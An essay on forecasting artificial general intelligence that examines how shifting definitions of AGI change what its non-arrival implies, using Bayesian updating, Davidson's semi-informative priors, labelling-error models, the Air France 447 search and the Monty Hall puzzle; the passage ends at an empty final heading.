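# What the Non-Arrival of AGI Tells a Forecaster When the Definition Keeps Moving

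## What it means to say that AGI has not arrived

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly human-level ability across most cognitive tasks. People have been guessing at its arrival date for decades, and many forecasters treat each year without it as evidence about when it will arrive. Suppose that in 2015 a forecaster gave AGI even odds of existing by the end of 2025. When 2025 ends, hardly anyone says that AGI exists, so the forecaster decides that the problem was harder than it looked and moves the date to 2035.

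AGI has not arrived by a given date if people have not judged it to exist by then. They make that judgment by comparing the machines of the day with a definition. Nobody can observe the absence of AGI as directly as the absence of a late train, because everyone waiting for a train agrees about what a train is. The judgment about AGI can change because machines improve, but it can also change, or fail to change, because the definition has moved.

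Suppose a forecaster predicted in 2015 that AGI would arrive by 2025, and by AGI meant a machine that could talk sensibly about almost any subject, pass university exams and write working programs. Such machines existed by 2025. If the forecaster had since come to expect that AGI would also learn a new job over several months without help, they would still say in 2025 that AGI had not arrived. But the 2015 forecast was correct under the definition it used, so it would be a mistake to revise it by moving the date to 2035.

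The verdict can also depend on the definition when the systems are the same. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, applied several families of definition to the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed under definitions based on task performance. It failed under Google DeepMind's ladder of capability levels, a battery modelled on human intelligence tests, and the researcher François Chollet's measure of how efficiently a system picks up new skills. It could not be judged under economic definitions without data on how much labour AI had replaced. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone and used evidence from 2024 and 2025, so some of the verdicts may well be out of date. The disagreement among them is harder to dismiss, since they all concern the same systems.

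### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud worried about arms races between countries with self-replicating factories, and he thought advanced AI would make those races faster. He used the term for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can stand in for a human intelligence in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. They did not have to be conscious or copy the brain, as long as they could replace people in jobs from running a mine to planning a battle. He also expected real AI to develop through odd, only roughly human-like forms and to bypass human equivalence, which would make it hard to name a year in which machines reach the human level.

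The people who popularized the term did not know about Gubrud's paper. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he emailed friends to ask for a less controversial title, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for roughly the same idea, but that phrase implied that existing systems were weak, and the philosopher John Searle had used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds.

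In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Goertzel said Gubrud had used the term "in passing". That slightly understates Gubrud's role, because he had written down a fairly demanding definition, while Goertzel and his friends had picked a book title. Goertzel acknowledged that no real system is ever totally general and that, outside of abstract mathematics, nobody has a clear idea of what intelligence means. Two people who gave dates for "AGI" in the 2000s may therefore have been forecasting different events.

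### Three ways to decide whether it is here

A forecast needs a rule for telling whether it came true. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists proposals ranging from Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, to an "employment test" and a "coffee test", and concludes that no test is generally accepted. Most of the rules people use fall into three kinds.

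A benchmark-based definition counts AGI as arrived when a system reaches set scores on named tests. Aguilera Briones describes one such proposal, by thirty-three authors who started from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological model that divides human intelligence into component abilities. They set the bar at the cognitive versatility of a well-educated adult. Existing systems showed a jagged profile on their tests, with strong results in knowledge-heavy areas and critical weaknesses in basic functions such as storing long-term memories. Such a rule is attractive because two people with the same test results should reach the same verdict, though they may still argue over who got to choose the tests.

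A functional definition puts less weight on scores and counts AGI as arrived when systems can do a stated share of real human work. The best-known example is in OpenAI's Charter, first published in April 2018, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

The definition in OpenAI's Charter is hard to apply. "Most" economically valuable work could refer to hours worked, wages paid or the number of distinct tasks, and "humans" could mean average workers or the best ones. Physical work is economically valuable too, so whether a system that could do every desk job but no plumbing qualifies depends on how one counts. METR's *AGI*, a short overview by an organisation that evaluates AI systems, settles some of these points by defining AGI as AI that can take over nearly all work that needs no body, do it as well as an expert would, and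 complete complicated projects lasting months. A system that cannot do physical work can therefore be AGI under METR's definition, but it must work at expert level, which the Charter does not specify. A forecaster could sensibly give the two definitions dates that are years apart. OpenAI's own wording also varies. *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the phrase "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which does not mention work.

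A declaration-based criterion is met when a named company or panel announces that AGI exists. The example with the most money behind it is a clause in OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft, its largest early backer. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's board would decide when the company had attained AGI, and that Microsoft's licences would cover only technology from before that point. The clause therefore gave OpenAI a commercial reason to declare AGI and Microsoft a reason to hope it would not.

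*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) reports that the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter had not changed since at least March 2019, but the working rule in the contract changed repeatedly. Willison quotes a press report that under a 2023 agreement AGI would require systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits for OpenAI's earliest investors. In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft added an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI, and OpenAI said its revenue-sharing payments would last until the panel verified one. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*, the companies had not said who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or what AGI meant. In April 2026 OpenAI announced that the payments would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which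 Willison interpreted as the end of the clause.

When a board or panel decides whether AGI has arrived, "AGI has not arrived" means that it has made no announcement. The lack of an announcement is some evidence about the machines, but also about the members, their lawyers and what they would lose by making one.

Some definitions divide AGI into levels, so whether it has arrived has no single yes-or-no answer. Google DeepMind's 2023 framework, which METR summarises, has five levels from "Emerging" to "Superhuman", and it classed the ChatGPT and Gemini of the time as "Emerging AGI". Aguilera Briones points out that a higher level, "Competent AGI", is closest to what most people had previously meant by AGI. A reader could therefore report that AGI had arrived by 2023 based on the label alone, or that it had not based on the rest of the framework.

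### Standards that rise and standards that fall

Definitional drift is any change over time in what a term is taken to require, in any direction and for good or bad reasons. The best-known kind in AI is upward drift. Observers have long complained that people stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, a tendency called the AI effect. This happened with reading printed text, recognising speech and playing chess. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, called the effect an odd paradox in her book *Machines Who Think*, because other disciplines absorb AI's successes and leave AI researchers with only the problems they have not solved. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter credited the computer scientist Larry Tesler with saying that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. The roboticist Rodney Brooks complained in 2002 that once people understand how a system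 works, they dismiss it as just computation.

These are aphorisms from people in or close to AI research, who may feel that the field gets too little credit. They also leave open whether the change of mind was a mistake. Someone may move the goalposts, changing what counts as success after a machine has met or nearly met the original standard. Or they may have learned something from the machine, such as that a task everybody thought needed general intelligence never did. The difference doesn't matter for the forecaster's records, because in both cases the forecast is checked against a higher standard than the one it was made with.

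The opposite error, reading far more understanding into a computer's output than is warranted, is older than the term AGI. It is called the ELIZA effect, after a program that Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT described in 1966. ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's statements back into questions. Some users credited it with understanding and motives, and Weizenbaum was shocked by how little exposure this took. Hofstadter's example of the effect is a customer who thinks a cash machine is grateful because it displays "THANK YOU". How deeply ELIZA's users were fooled is open to dispute. The media scholar Noah Wardrip-Fruin has argued that long sessions usually turn into play, with users either trying to make the program fail or helping it stay coherent.

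The ELIZA effect is a mistake about what a machine can do and does not change the definition of AGI. But it affects a forecaster in much the same way as a lowered standard. Someone who accepts fluent talk as proof of general ability has in practice replaced a hard test with an easy one, and will say too soon that AGI has arrived.

The definition of AGI can drift in either direction. If people raise the standard, they can miss an arrival, and a forecaster who was right will push the date back. Lowering it leads people to announce an arrival early and credit a forecaster who was wrong. Both seem to be happening now. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser writes that the field used to redraw the boundary after every advance to keep machines and humans apart, while the leading AI companies are now trying to collapse the distinction. But he also quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice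 president at Google, who says that many people now use "AGI" for what he would call superintelligence, a much higher bar than human level. Musser concludes that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, but that by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. In September 2026, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA and the president of OpenAI said that AGI was here. As the AGI Society noted, neither gave a definition or a test, so we can't tell from their statements which of these standards they meant.

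### What a forecast contains

A careful forecaster gives a probability distribution over arrival dates rather than a single year, with some probability set aside for "much later" and "never". In a survey that Aguilera Briones cites, experts put a 10% chance on high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. (The survey defined this as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is stricter than most definitions of AGI.) The figures are old by now, but they show how to read such a forecast. They imply a 40% chance of arrival between 2027 and 2047, and a 50% chance that it comes later or never.

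The median forecast is the year by which the running total reaches 50%, in this case 2047. Newspapers tend to report it as the year in which experts "expect" AGI, which is misleading because the forecaster thinks AGI is equally likely to have arrived or not by then. Even if the probabilities are exactly right, the median year will pass without AGI half of the time. So the forecaster who in 2015 gave even odds of AGI by 2025 would not have been refuted when 2025 ended without it, even if the definition had stayed the same.

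A forecaster can keep the definition of AGI from moving by using resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether and when a forecasting question is answered yes. The question "Will there be AGI by 2030?" has none. A usable version would specify which abilities or scores are required, whether an unreleased system counts, who judges and from what evidence, and what happens if the chosen test disappears before the deadline. This becomes a fixed criterion if the forecaster writes it all down before the outcome is known and doesn't change it afterward. A system can meet the criterion and still lack what the forecaster cared about, but the forecast and the check will concern the same event. A forecaster who wrote nothing down in 2015 can check the forecast only against today's opinion of what AGI means, which may have changed since then.

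## The probability theory: how far non-arrival should move a forecast

Suppose the forecaster from 2015 had written down a criterion for AGI and kept it. They gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2025, 25% between 2026 and 2035, 15% later than that, and 10% never. At the end of 2025 no system meets the criterion, so the forecaster had assigned half of their probability to dates that have now passed.

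Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows what to do with that half. Write T for the date on which machines first meet the criterion. The probability of a particular date x, once t has passed without AGI, is

P(T = x | T > t) = P(T > t | T = x) × P(T = x) / P(T > t)

The first term on the right is zero for any date that has already passed, because AGI would have arrived by now, and one for any later date. The forecaster therefore rules out the past dates and divides the remaining probabilities by P(T > t), the probability they had given to AGI not arriving by now. Here that is 50%, so each remaining probability doubles, to 50% for 2026 to 2035, 30% for later and 20% for never. The median moves from 2025 to 2035.

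This forecaster is therefore right to move their median back ten years, provided the criterion stayed fixed. But the size of that move depends on how they had spread the second half of their probability. If they had put 45% on 2026 and 2027, the median would have moved by only two years.

*A Theoretical Model for Grit in Pursuing Ambitious Ends* (2025) applies the same rule to an agent deciding how long to persist with something that may never succeed. Once every date the agent thought possible has passed, the agent becomes certain that success will never come. A forecaster who puts no probability on late dates for AGI will likewise become certain that it will never arrive once the earlier dates have passed, however weak their reasons for ruling out the later ones.

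Non-arrival can also make a forecaster less confident that AGI will ever come but more confident that it will come next year, without contradiction. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) describes a search for a letter that has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers, each equally likely. After four empty drawers, the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen from 80% to 67%, but the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 17%. The same can happen to someone waiting for a bus that may have stopped running for the night.

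How far confidence should fall when AI doesn't arrive depends on how concentrated the forecast was. In *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff*, a forum thread from 2011, one commenter started with a 90% chance that AI would be created at all and spread its arrival evenly over 2000 to 2100. If AI hasn't arrived by 2050, the 90% falls only to 82%, and by 2070 it is still 73%. The commenter then tried a bell curve centred on 2050 with a standard deviation of ten years. Confidence is again 82% in 2050 but falls to 17% by 2070, because this forecast put nearly all of the original 90% on the years around 2050.

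### Counting the years since 1956

A desk has a last drawer, and nobody knows whether AI research has one. Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, built a forecast for that situation. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference that founded the field. Since then they have received only yearly figures on the inputs to AI research, plus the news that AGI has not arrived. (AGI here means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost.)

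One starting point is Laplace's rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace used to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and initially assumes that every value of that chance is equally likely. After n failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(n + 2). This gives implausibly high odds for the early years of AI. Davidson points out that, in 1956, the field's founders would have had to give themselves a 50% chance of building AGI in the first year and 91% within ten years.

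Davidson keeps the trials but changes the starting point, using two numbers. The first-trial probability, f, is the chance of success in the first year. The number of virtual successes, v, controls how quickly failures wear that estimate down. One can think of the forecaster as having already seen some imaginary trials, v of which succeeded. For successes to make up a fraction f of them, there must be v/f imaginary trials in total. After n real failures the total is v/f + n, still with only v successes, so the chance of success on the next trial is

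v / (v/f + n) = 1 / (1/f + n/v)

Davidson's central value for f is 1/300, with v = 1. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to the framework, counts 65 failed years from 1956 to 2021. Those failures lower the chance of AGI in the next year from 1/300 (0.33%) to 1/(300 + 65), or 1/365 (0.27%). The chance of AGI in the fifteen years from 2022 to 2036 is 4.0%. It would have been 4.8% if the forecaster had ignored the failures.

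I'll-effects of a bad starting point are easy to see when f varies and v stays at 1:

| First-trial probability | Chance for the next year after 65 failures | Fall caused by the failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/67 | 97% |
| 1/50 | 1/115 | 57% |
| 1/100 | 1/165 | 39% |
| 1/300 | 1/365 | 18% |
| 1/1000 | 1/1065 | 6% |

Someone who expected quick success should lose much of their confidence after 65 years of failure. But a forecaster with f = 1/300 and v = 1 thought in 1956 that AGI was as likely as not to take more than 299 years, so 65 years without it should hardly surprise them.

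The choice of v also matters, though less within the range Davidson finds reasonable, 0.5 to 1. If f is 1/100 and 50 years pass without success, the chance of success in the next year falls to 1/150 with v = 1. With v = 0.1 it falls to 1/600, which would make sense only for someone who believed from the start that AGI was either very easy or very hard. With v = 10 it falls only to 1/105, as if the forecaster had known almost exactly how hard the problem was.

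Most of the result therefore depends on f, and a forecaster can't learn from non-arrival what f should have been in 1956. Davidson looked for evidence about f in the history of other projects. Eleven ambitious goals that scientific fields had achieved took a median of 75 years, though a list of successes leaves out the failures. Notable mathematical conjectures had about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in any given year. Davidson calls all of these arguments "fairly weak" and settles on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100 for f.

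The framework can also allow for AGI being impossible. If the forecaster starts with a 20% chance that AGI is impossible and uses f = 1/300 for the remaining 80%, non-arrival by 2020 raises the 20% only to 23%. With f = 1/10, it would rise to 67%, which Davidson considers a reason not to start with such a high f.

Davidson combined several versions of the model and estimated about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with plausible inputs giving anything from 1% to 18%. More generally, the failure to build AGI so far counts mainly against very short timelines, and cannot by itself justify a very low probability for the next couple of decades. A forecaster who gives 1% must have thought before the research began that AGI would probably take many centuries.

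*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) uses a related economic model. Households decide how much to save while they wait for an AI that requires several breakthroughs of unknown difficulty, and they revise their expectations every year. The model assumes that households can tell whether the AI has been invented, which is doubtful for AGI.

### When machines can arrive without the label

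A forecaster observes whether people have declared that AGI exists, which is not the same as observing T. Write R for the date of the declaration. If people never declare AGI too early, there are two ways to reach a date t without a declaration:

P(R > t) = P(T > t) + P(T ≤ t and R > t)

The first term covers the case where machines still fall short of the original standard. The second covers the case where they have met it but people have not said so, perhaps because the standard has since risen. Anyone who treats non-arrival as purely a fact about machines is assuming that the second term is zero.

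A forecaster starts with even odds between two hypotheses about AI progress. Under the fast hypothesis, machines had a 60% chance of meeting the original standard by now, and under the slow one they had a 10% chance. If the label is perfect, so that AGI is declared exactly when machines meet that standard, the chance of seeing no declaration by now is 40% under the fast hypothesis and 90% under the slow one. Seeing no declaration therefore lowers the probability of the fast hypothesis from 50% to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.9), or 31%.

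Suppose that half of all arrivals go unlabelled. On the fast hypothesis, the chance of no declaration becomes 40% plus half of 60%, or 70%. On the slow one, it becomes 90% plus half of 10%, or 95%. The probability of the fast hypothesis then falls only to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.95), or 42%. The chance that machines have already met the original standard is now 21%, since unlabelled arrivals account for 0.30 + 0.05 out of a total of 1.65.

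| Share of arrivals that go unlabelled | Probability of the fast hypothesis | Chance that machines have already met the original standard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 0% |
| A quarter | 37% | 12% |
| Half | 42% | 21% |
| Three quarters | 47% | 29% |
| All | 50% | 35% |

If every arrival goes unlabelled, the forecaster learns nothing. The fast hypothesis stays at 50%, and the chance that machines have already met the standard stays at 35%. A forecaster who responds to non-arrival only by forecasting a later date leaves out the last column of the table.

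Search planners have dealt with the same kind of error at sea. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on June 1, 2009. Its two flight recorders carried beacons designed to send out sound signals underwater. Ships listened for 31 days and heard nothing. If the beacons had been certain to work and the ships certain to hear them, that silence would have ruled out the whole area the ships had covered.

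Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* how they made a new probability map after two years of failed searches. For each possible location, they multiplied the old probability by the chance that the search would have missed a wreck there, then rescaled the results to sum to one. They put the chance of hearing a beacon within range at 77%, allowing for weak detection and for damage in the crash. A location near the ships' tracks therefore kept 23% of its old probability before rescaling.

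Even 77% was too high. Stone and colleagues doubted the beacons, so they made a second map that assumed both had failed. Searchers found the wreck in April 2011, after a week, in a high-probability part of that second map. The ships had thoroughly covered that area. One recovered beacon made no signal even when investigators connected it to a fully charged battery.

Stone and colleagues wrote that, in hindsight, they should have calculated the probabilities of beacon failure and wreck location together. *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014) adds that a joint calculation would have been better than providing two maps, one for working beacons and one for dead ones. The lack of a signal was evidence about whether the beacons worked as well as where the wreck was. Likewise, a year in which nobody declares AGI is evidence about how reliably people would declare it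 as well as whether it has arrived. A forecaster who does not know how often they miss an arrival has to estimate both at once.

The two problems also tend to be linked. In my table's example, I in effect assumed that people overlook the same share of arrivals under both hypotheses. But if impressive machines lead people to raise their standards, people will overlook a larger share of arrivals when progress is fast. Suppose they miss nine in ten under the fast hypothesis and half under the slow one. The chance of no declaration is then 94% under the fast hypothesis and 95% under the slow one, so the lack of a declaration gives a forecaster almost no evidence about which is true.

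Stone's team could estimate from earlier crashes that a beacon had an 80% chance of surviving, but there are no earlier AGIs from which to estimate the miss rate, or how often people fail to declare an AGI that has arrived. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists the lack of resolved predictions among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting, and this affects estimates of the miss rate as much as it affects the forecasts.

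### A standard that rises with the machines

A simple model shows how a rising standard can separate T from R. Suppose the capability of the best AI system is 10 points today and grows by 5 points a year, so after t years it is 10 + 5t. If AGI requires a fixed 30 points, machines reach it after 4 years, when 10 + 5t = 30.

If the bar instead rises by 4 points a year, machines reach it when 10 + 5t = 30 + 4t, which is after 20 years. By then their capability is 110 points, more than three times what the original standard required. They met that standard after 4 years, so for the next 16 years forecasters keep recording failures even though the event they first asked about has happened.

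If the bar rises by 5 points a year, the gap stays at 20 points forever and machines never reach it. If the bar rises faster than that, they fall further behind every year while still improving at exactly the same pace. In general, with the bar rising by r points a year and r below 5, the wait is 20/(5 − r) years. It grows slowly at first and then very quickly:

| Yearly rise in the bar | Years until a declaration |
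|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 |
| 4.5 | 40 |
| 5 or more | never |

Real capabilities don't fit on a single scale, and definitions don't rise by a fixed amount each year, but the model shows how a forecaster can misjudge AI progress. If capability rises by 5 points a year and the bar by 4, the gap shrinks by only 1 point a year. Someone who watches the gap can correctly predict that AGI will be declared in year 20 and still badly underestimate how quickly the machines are improving, by taking a fifth of the true speed for the whole.

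People can also raise a standard by adding requirements to it. Davidson considered the case where AGI consists of several independent parts, none of which anyone has achieved since 1956. If the forecast for each part uses Laplace's overly hopeful starting point, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 20% with one part remaining, 4% with two and 0.8% with three. Adding one requirement to a definition can therefore cut a forecast by a factor of five, even if the machines haven't changed. Davidson acknowledges that assuming independence exaggerates this effect, because progress on one part of intelligence is usually evidence about the others.

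### Which forecasts a bad label distorts

A few mislabelled years make very little difference to a forecast that counts from 1956, and hardly anyone would change a plan because of them. With f = 1/300 and v = 1 again, a forecaster who decides that the label has been worthless for the last five of the 65 years counts 60 failures instead of 65, so the chance for the next year is 1/360 instead of 1/365. The chance that machines met the original standard unnoticed during those five years is about 1.4%.

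Non-arrival can count more heavily against a forecast concentrated on a short period. Suppose that in 2020 someone gave even odds to two theories, one implying a 90% chance of AGI by the end of 2025 and the other a 5% chance. If nobody has declared AGI by then and every arrival would be labelled, the first theory drops from 50% to about 10%, which most people would call a refutation. If half of arrivals go unlabelled, it drops only to 36%, and there is a 31% chance that machines have already met the original standard. If all arrivals go unlabelled, the first theory stays at 50%.

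The bell curve from the 2011 thread is even more sensitive. With a perfect label, confidence that AI would ever be created fell to 17% by 2070. If half of arrivals go unlabelled, that confidence would be 82%, nearly all of it from cases in which AI had already arrived unrecognised.

A forecaster who blames a failed short-term forecast on a shifting definition of AGI needs independent reasons to think the definition shifted, such as a criterion written before the deadline that today's systems meet. Otherwise, forecasters could excuse any failed forecast this way.

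Some forecasts fall in between. Davidson also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system. That computing power has grown especially fast in recent years, so those years contain a disproportionate share of the trials. People also disagree most about whether to call something AGI in those years, so mislabelling would distort this version of the model more than the one that counts calendar years.

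### When the standard falls

A lowered standard causes the opposite error, in which people declare AGI before machines have met the original definition. Suppose the bar in the points model starts at 30 and falls by 5 points a year. Capability reaches it after 2 years, at 20 points, and a forecaster who predicted AGI in 2 years will get credit even though capability is still 2 years away from the original 30.

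A falling bar does more limited damage than a rising one. In this model, machines reach 30 points after 4 years, so a falling bar can make the declaration at most 4 years early, while a rising bar can delay it indefinitely.

A declaration of AGI is weaker evidence for the fast hypothesis if people sometimes make it prematurely. The fast and slow hypotheses again give AGI a 60% and a 10% chance of having arrived by now. If people always recognize an arrival, but also declare AGI half of the time when machines fall short, the chance of a declaration is 80% on the fast hypothesis and 55% on the slow one. A declaration then raises the probability of the fast hypothesis from 50% to 59%. It would have raised it to 86% if people declared AGI only when it had arrived. After a declaration, the chance that machines have met the original standard is only 52%.

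Non-arrival, however, remains equally strong evidence. If people have lowered the standard and still haven't declared AGI, machines certainly haven't met the original one. The chance of no declaration falls by half on both hypotheses, from 40% to 20% and from 90% to 45%, so their ratio doesn't change and the fast hypothesis again falls to 31%. A forecaster who suspects that standards have risen should therefore give less weight to the lack of a declaration, and one who suspects that they have fallen should give less weight to declarations. The second adjustment applies when executives announce AGI without defining it, as the heads of large AI companies now sometimes do.

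Both errors can occur together, because different people use different definitions. The label becomes useless when people are just as likely to declare AGI whether or not machines have met the original standard, even if they declare it often.

### Watching the machines instead

The main reply to this is that a forecaster who can see what AI systems do should update on that and doesn't need the label. In the points model, someone who can read the capability scale knows that machines passed 30 points in year 4 and can compare the same reading with any other bar they care about, whether or not anyone has announced AGI.

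In terms of probability, the reply is that once a forecaster knows the capabilities, the declaration depends only on those capabilities and on how people talk about them. It would then be equally likely on the fast and slow hypotheses:

P(R > t | capabilities, fast) = P(R > t | capabilities, slow)

When that holds, the declaration cannot favour either hypothesis, and Bayes' rule leaves the odds between them alone.

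Davidson largely accepts this. The framework deliberately leaves out evidence about how close AI is to AGI and how quickly it is improving. Davidson notes that some people consider this the most important evidence. The framework is meant for the person in isolation, and the more a forecaster trusts direct evidence, the less they should rely on the framework. Someone predicting the density of transistors on a chip can measure it and extend the trend, so they would not count the years in which it had failed to reach some target.

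The reply also shows how a forecaster could count the same evidence twice. Davidson considered a forecaster who could already see from the state of AI research that AGI would not arrive by 2025. Ruling out those years in advance lowers the forecaster's central estimate for AGI by 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%, partly because fewer years remain. When 2025 does end without AGI, the forecaster should not lower the estimate again, because it already reflects that information.

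The equality above can fail, though, because people inside an AI company may know about systems that outsiders can't test. Outsiders can then learn something about capabilities from a declaration by these insiders, or from a conspicuous lack of one. How much they can learn depends on how much they can't see and on whether the insiders use the same definition.

Direct observation also requires judgement. Another commenter in *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff* listed what AI could do in 2011, including beating humans at chess and transcribing speech, and said that these abilities revealed little about the chance of a general AI that could rapidly improve itself. The commenter asked whether people would recognise the relevant evidence. A forecaster with a long list of test results still has to decide which abilities count and whether the tests measure them. If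 they decide after seeing the results, the standard can move just as easily as the definition of "AGI".

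## When the rule for declaring arrival is unknown or changes midway

To use the labelling-error model, a forecaster has to know how often people fail to declare an AGI that has arrived, and nobody knows that rate. Most forecasters ignore the problem. When they hear that there is no AGI, they rule out the dates that have passed and rescale the probabilities of the remaining ones. That works if the criterion for AGI is fixed. If people may have changed what they mean by "AGI", forecasters who do this make the same mistake that most people make in the Monty Hall puzzle, which is to ignore how the information they received was produced.

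### What the host's choice gives away

In the Monty Hall puzzle, a car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. A contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to show a goat, and the contestant must decide whether to switch to door 2. Ruling out door 3 leaves two doors that were equally likely to hide the car at the start, so switching seems to make no difference.

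Grünwald and Halpern call this naive conditioning in *Updating Probabilities*. The contestant has learned not only that door 3 hides a goat, but also that Monty chose to open it. He had to open door 3 if the car is behind door 2, but could have opened door 2 instead if the car is behind door 1. If he picks at random when he has a choice, he is twice as likely to open door 3 when the car is behind door 2 as when it is behind door 1, so switching wins two times out of three.

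Even the answer of 2/3 depends on Monty picking at random. If he opens door 3 whenever he can, the probability that the car is behind door 2 is 1/2. If he opens door 3 only when he has to, the car is certainly behind door 2. The contestant sees the same goat in every case and can't tell which rule Monty is following.

### Coarsening at random

Crossing out works under a condition that statisticians call coarsening at random. A report such as "the car is not behind door 3" is a coarser description of the world than the car's exact position. The condition is that the chance of the report must be the same for every state of the world compatible with it:

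P(report | state w) = P(report | state w′), for all states w and w′ that the report leaves possible

A Monty who picks at random when he has a choice of doors breaks this condition, because he opens door 3 half the time when the car is behind door 1 and always when it is behind door 2.

Suppose the forecaster who in 2015 gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2025 has heard only that nobody has declared it. If people never declare AGI too early, silence is certain when machines fall short of the 2015 standard. Coarsening at random then requires silence to be just as certain when machines have met it. In that case silence is not evidence either way, and the forecaster should still think there is a 50% chance that machines have met the standard. Ruling out the past dates would put that chance at 0%, which is right only if people declare every arrival.

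More years without a declaration won't show which of these is closer to the truth. Grünwald and Halpern cite a proof that, when there are finitely many possible reports, nobody can refute coarsening at random from the reports alone. They illustrate the problem with a drug trial in which some patients drop out. Researchers can count the dropouts and measure everyone else, but they still can't tell whether the drug worked differently on the people who left. A forecaster could likewise collect thirty years of statements that AGI isn't here without learning how many were about machines that met the 2015 standard. To find out, they would have to test the machines against that standard.

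### A range instead of a number

In *Updating Beliefs with Incomplete Observations*, De Cooman and Zaffalon considered how to update beliefs when the reporting mechanism is completely unknown. They imagine a disease that affects 1% of people and a test that is always right, but one patient's result is missing. The patient is certainly ill if only positive results go missing, and certainly well if only negative ones do. Without knowing why results go missing, a doctor can't rule out any probability of illness between 0% and 100%, and so can't conclude from the 1% rate that the patient is 99% likely to be healthy.

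Their rule is to consider every possible mechanism and keep the whole range of answers. They conclude that "naive updating is never justified" when the mechanism is unknown, except in trivial cases where every state that could have produced the report could have produced only that report. Grünwald and Halpern reached essentially the same result in a different way.

In the Monty Hall problem, the probability that the car is behind the remaining door can range from 1/2 to 1. If Monty may also decline to open a door, the range widens to 0 to 1, because he might open one only when the contestant has already picked the car.

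The same method gives a range for AGI. Let m be the share of arrivals that people fail to declare, and assume again that they never declare AGI too early. The chance that machines have already met the 2015 standard is then

0.5m / (0.5m + 0.5)

This is 0% if m is zero and 50% if m is one. The forecaster had put another 25% on arrival between 2026 and 2035, so their probability that machines will have met the standard by the end of 2035 ranges from 50% to 75%, depending on m. Crossing out the past dates gives only the lowest value, 50%.

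If people might also declare AGI too early, the chance that it has already arrived could be anything from 0% to 100%. It reaches 100% only if people always declare AGI when machines fall short and never declare it once machines succeed. Nobody thinks people behave this way, so a forecaster can reasonably exclude that case.

It seems better for a forecaster who is unsure about m, the share of arrivals that people miss, to argue openly for limits on it than to put probabilities on its possible values. Someone who can defend a miss rate between 20% and 60% gets a 17% to 38% chance that machines have already arrived, a range narrow enough to be useful. Putting probabilities on m is also valid, but the result depends on which probabilities the forecaster chooses. One who considers every value equally likely gets 33%, while one who expects people to miss 80% of arrivals gets 44%. The lack of a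 declaration is little help in deciding which of them is right, because it raises the first forecaster's average estimate of m only from 50% to 56%.

### Choosing the definition after seeing the machines

A changing definition doesn't always mislead. Grünwald and Halpern describe a procedure in which someone picks a sensor without regard to the state of the world and then reports its reading. Coarsening at random holds here, even though the choice of sensor varies.

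Suppose there are two definitions of AGI, an easy one and a hard one, and any machine that meets the hard one also meets the easy one. A forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that today's machines meet neither, a 40% chance that they meet only the easy one, and a 20% chance that they meet both. A panel then announces that machines have not met the hard definition.

If the panel tossed a coin beforehand to decide which definition to apply, the forecaster can cross out the 20%, which leaves a 50% chance that machines meet the easy definition. But suppose the panel always starts with the easy definition and turns to the hard one only when machines have met the easy one. A forecaster who knows this should conclude from the same announcement of failure that AGI has certainly arrived by the easy definition.

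People who raise their standards whenever machines reach them act like the second panel, except that they rarely say which definition they are using. This is a good reason to fix resolution criteria in advance. Grünwald and Halpern proved that coarsening at random is guaranteed only when the possible reports don't overlap, meaning that each state of the world can lead to only one report. Reports of whether a machine met a written criterion don't overlap, but reports of "AGI" and "not AGI" do if people can apply either label to the same machine.

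### A distinction nobody had drawn

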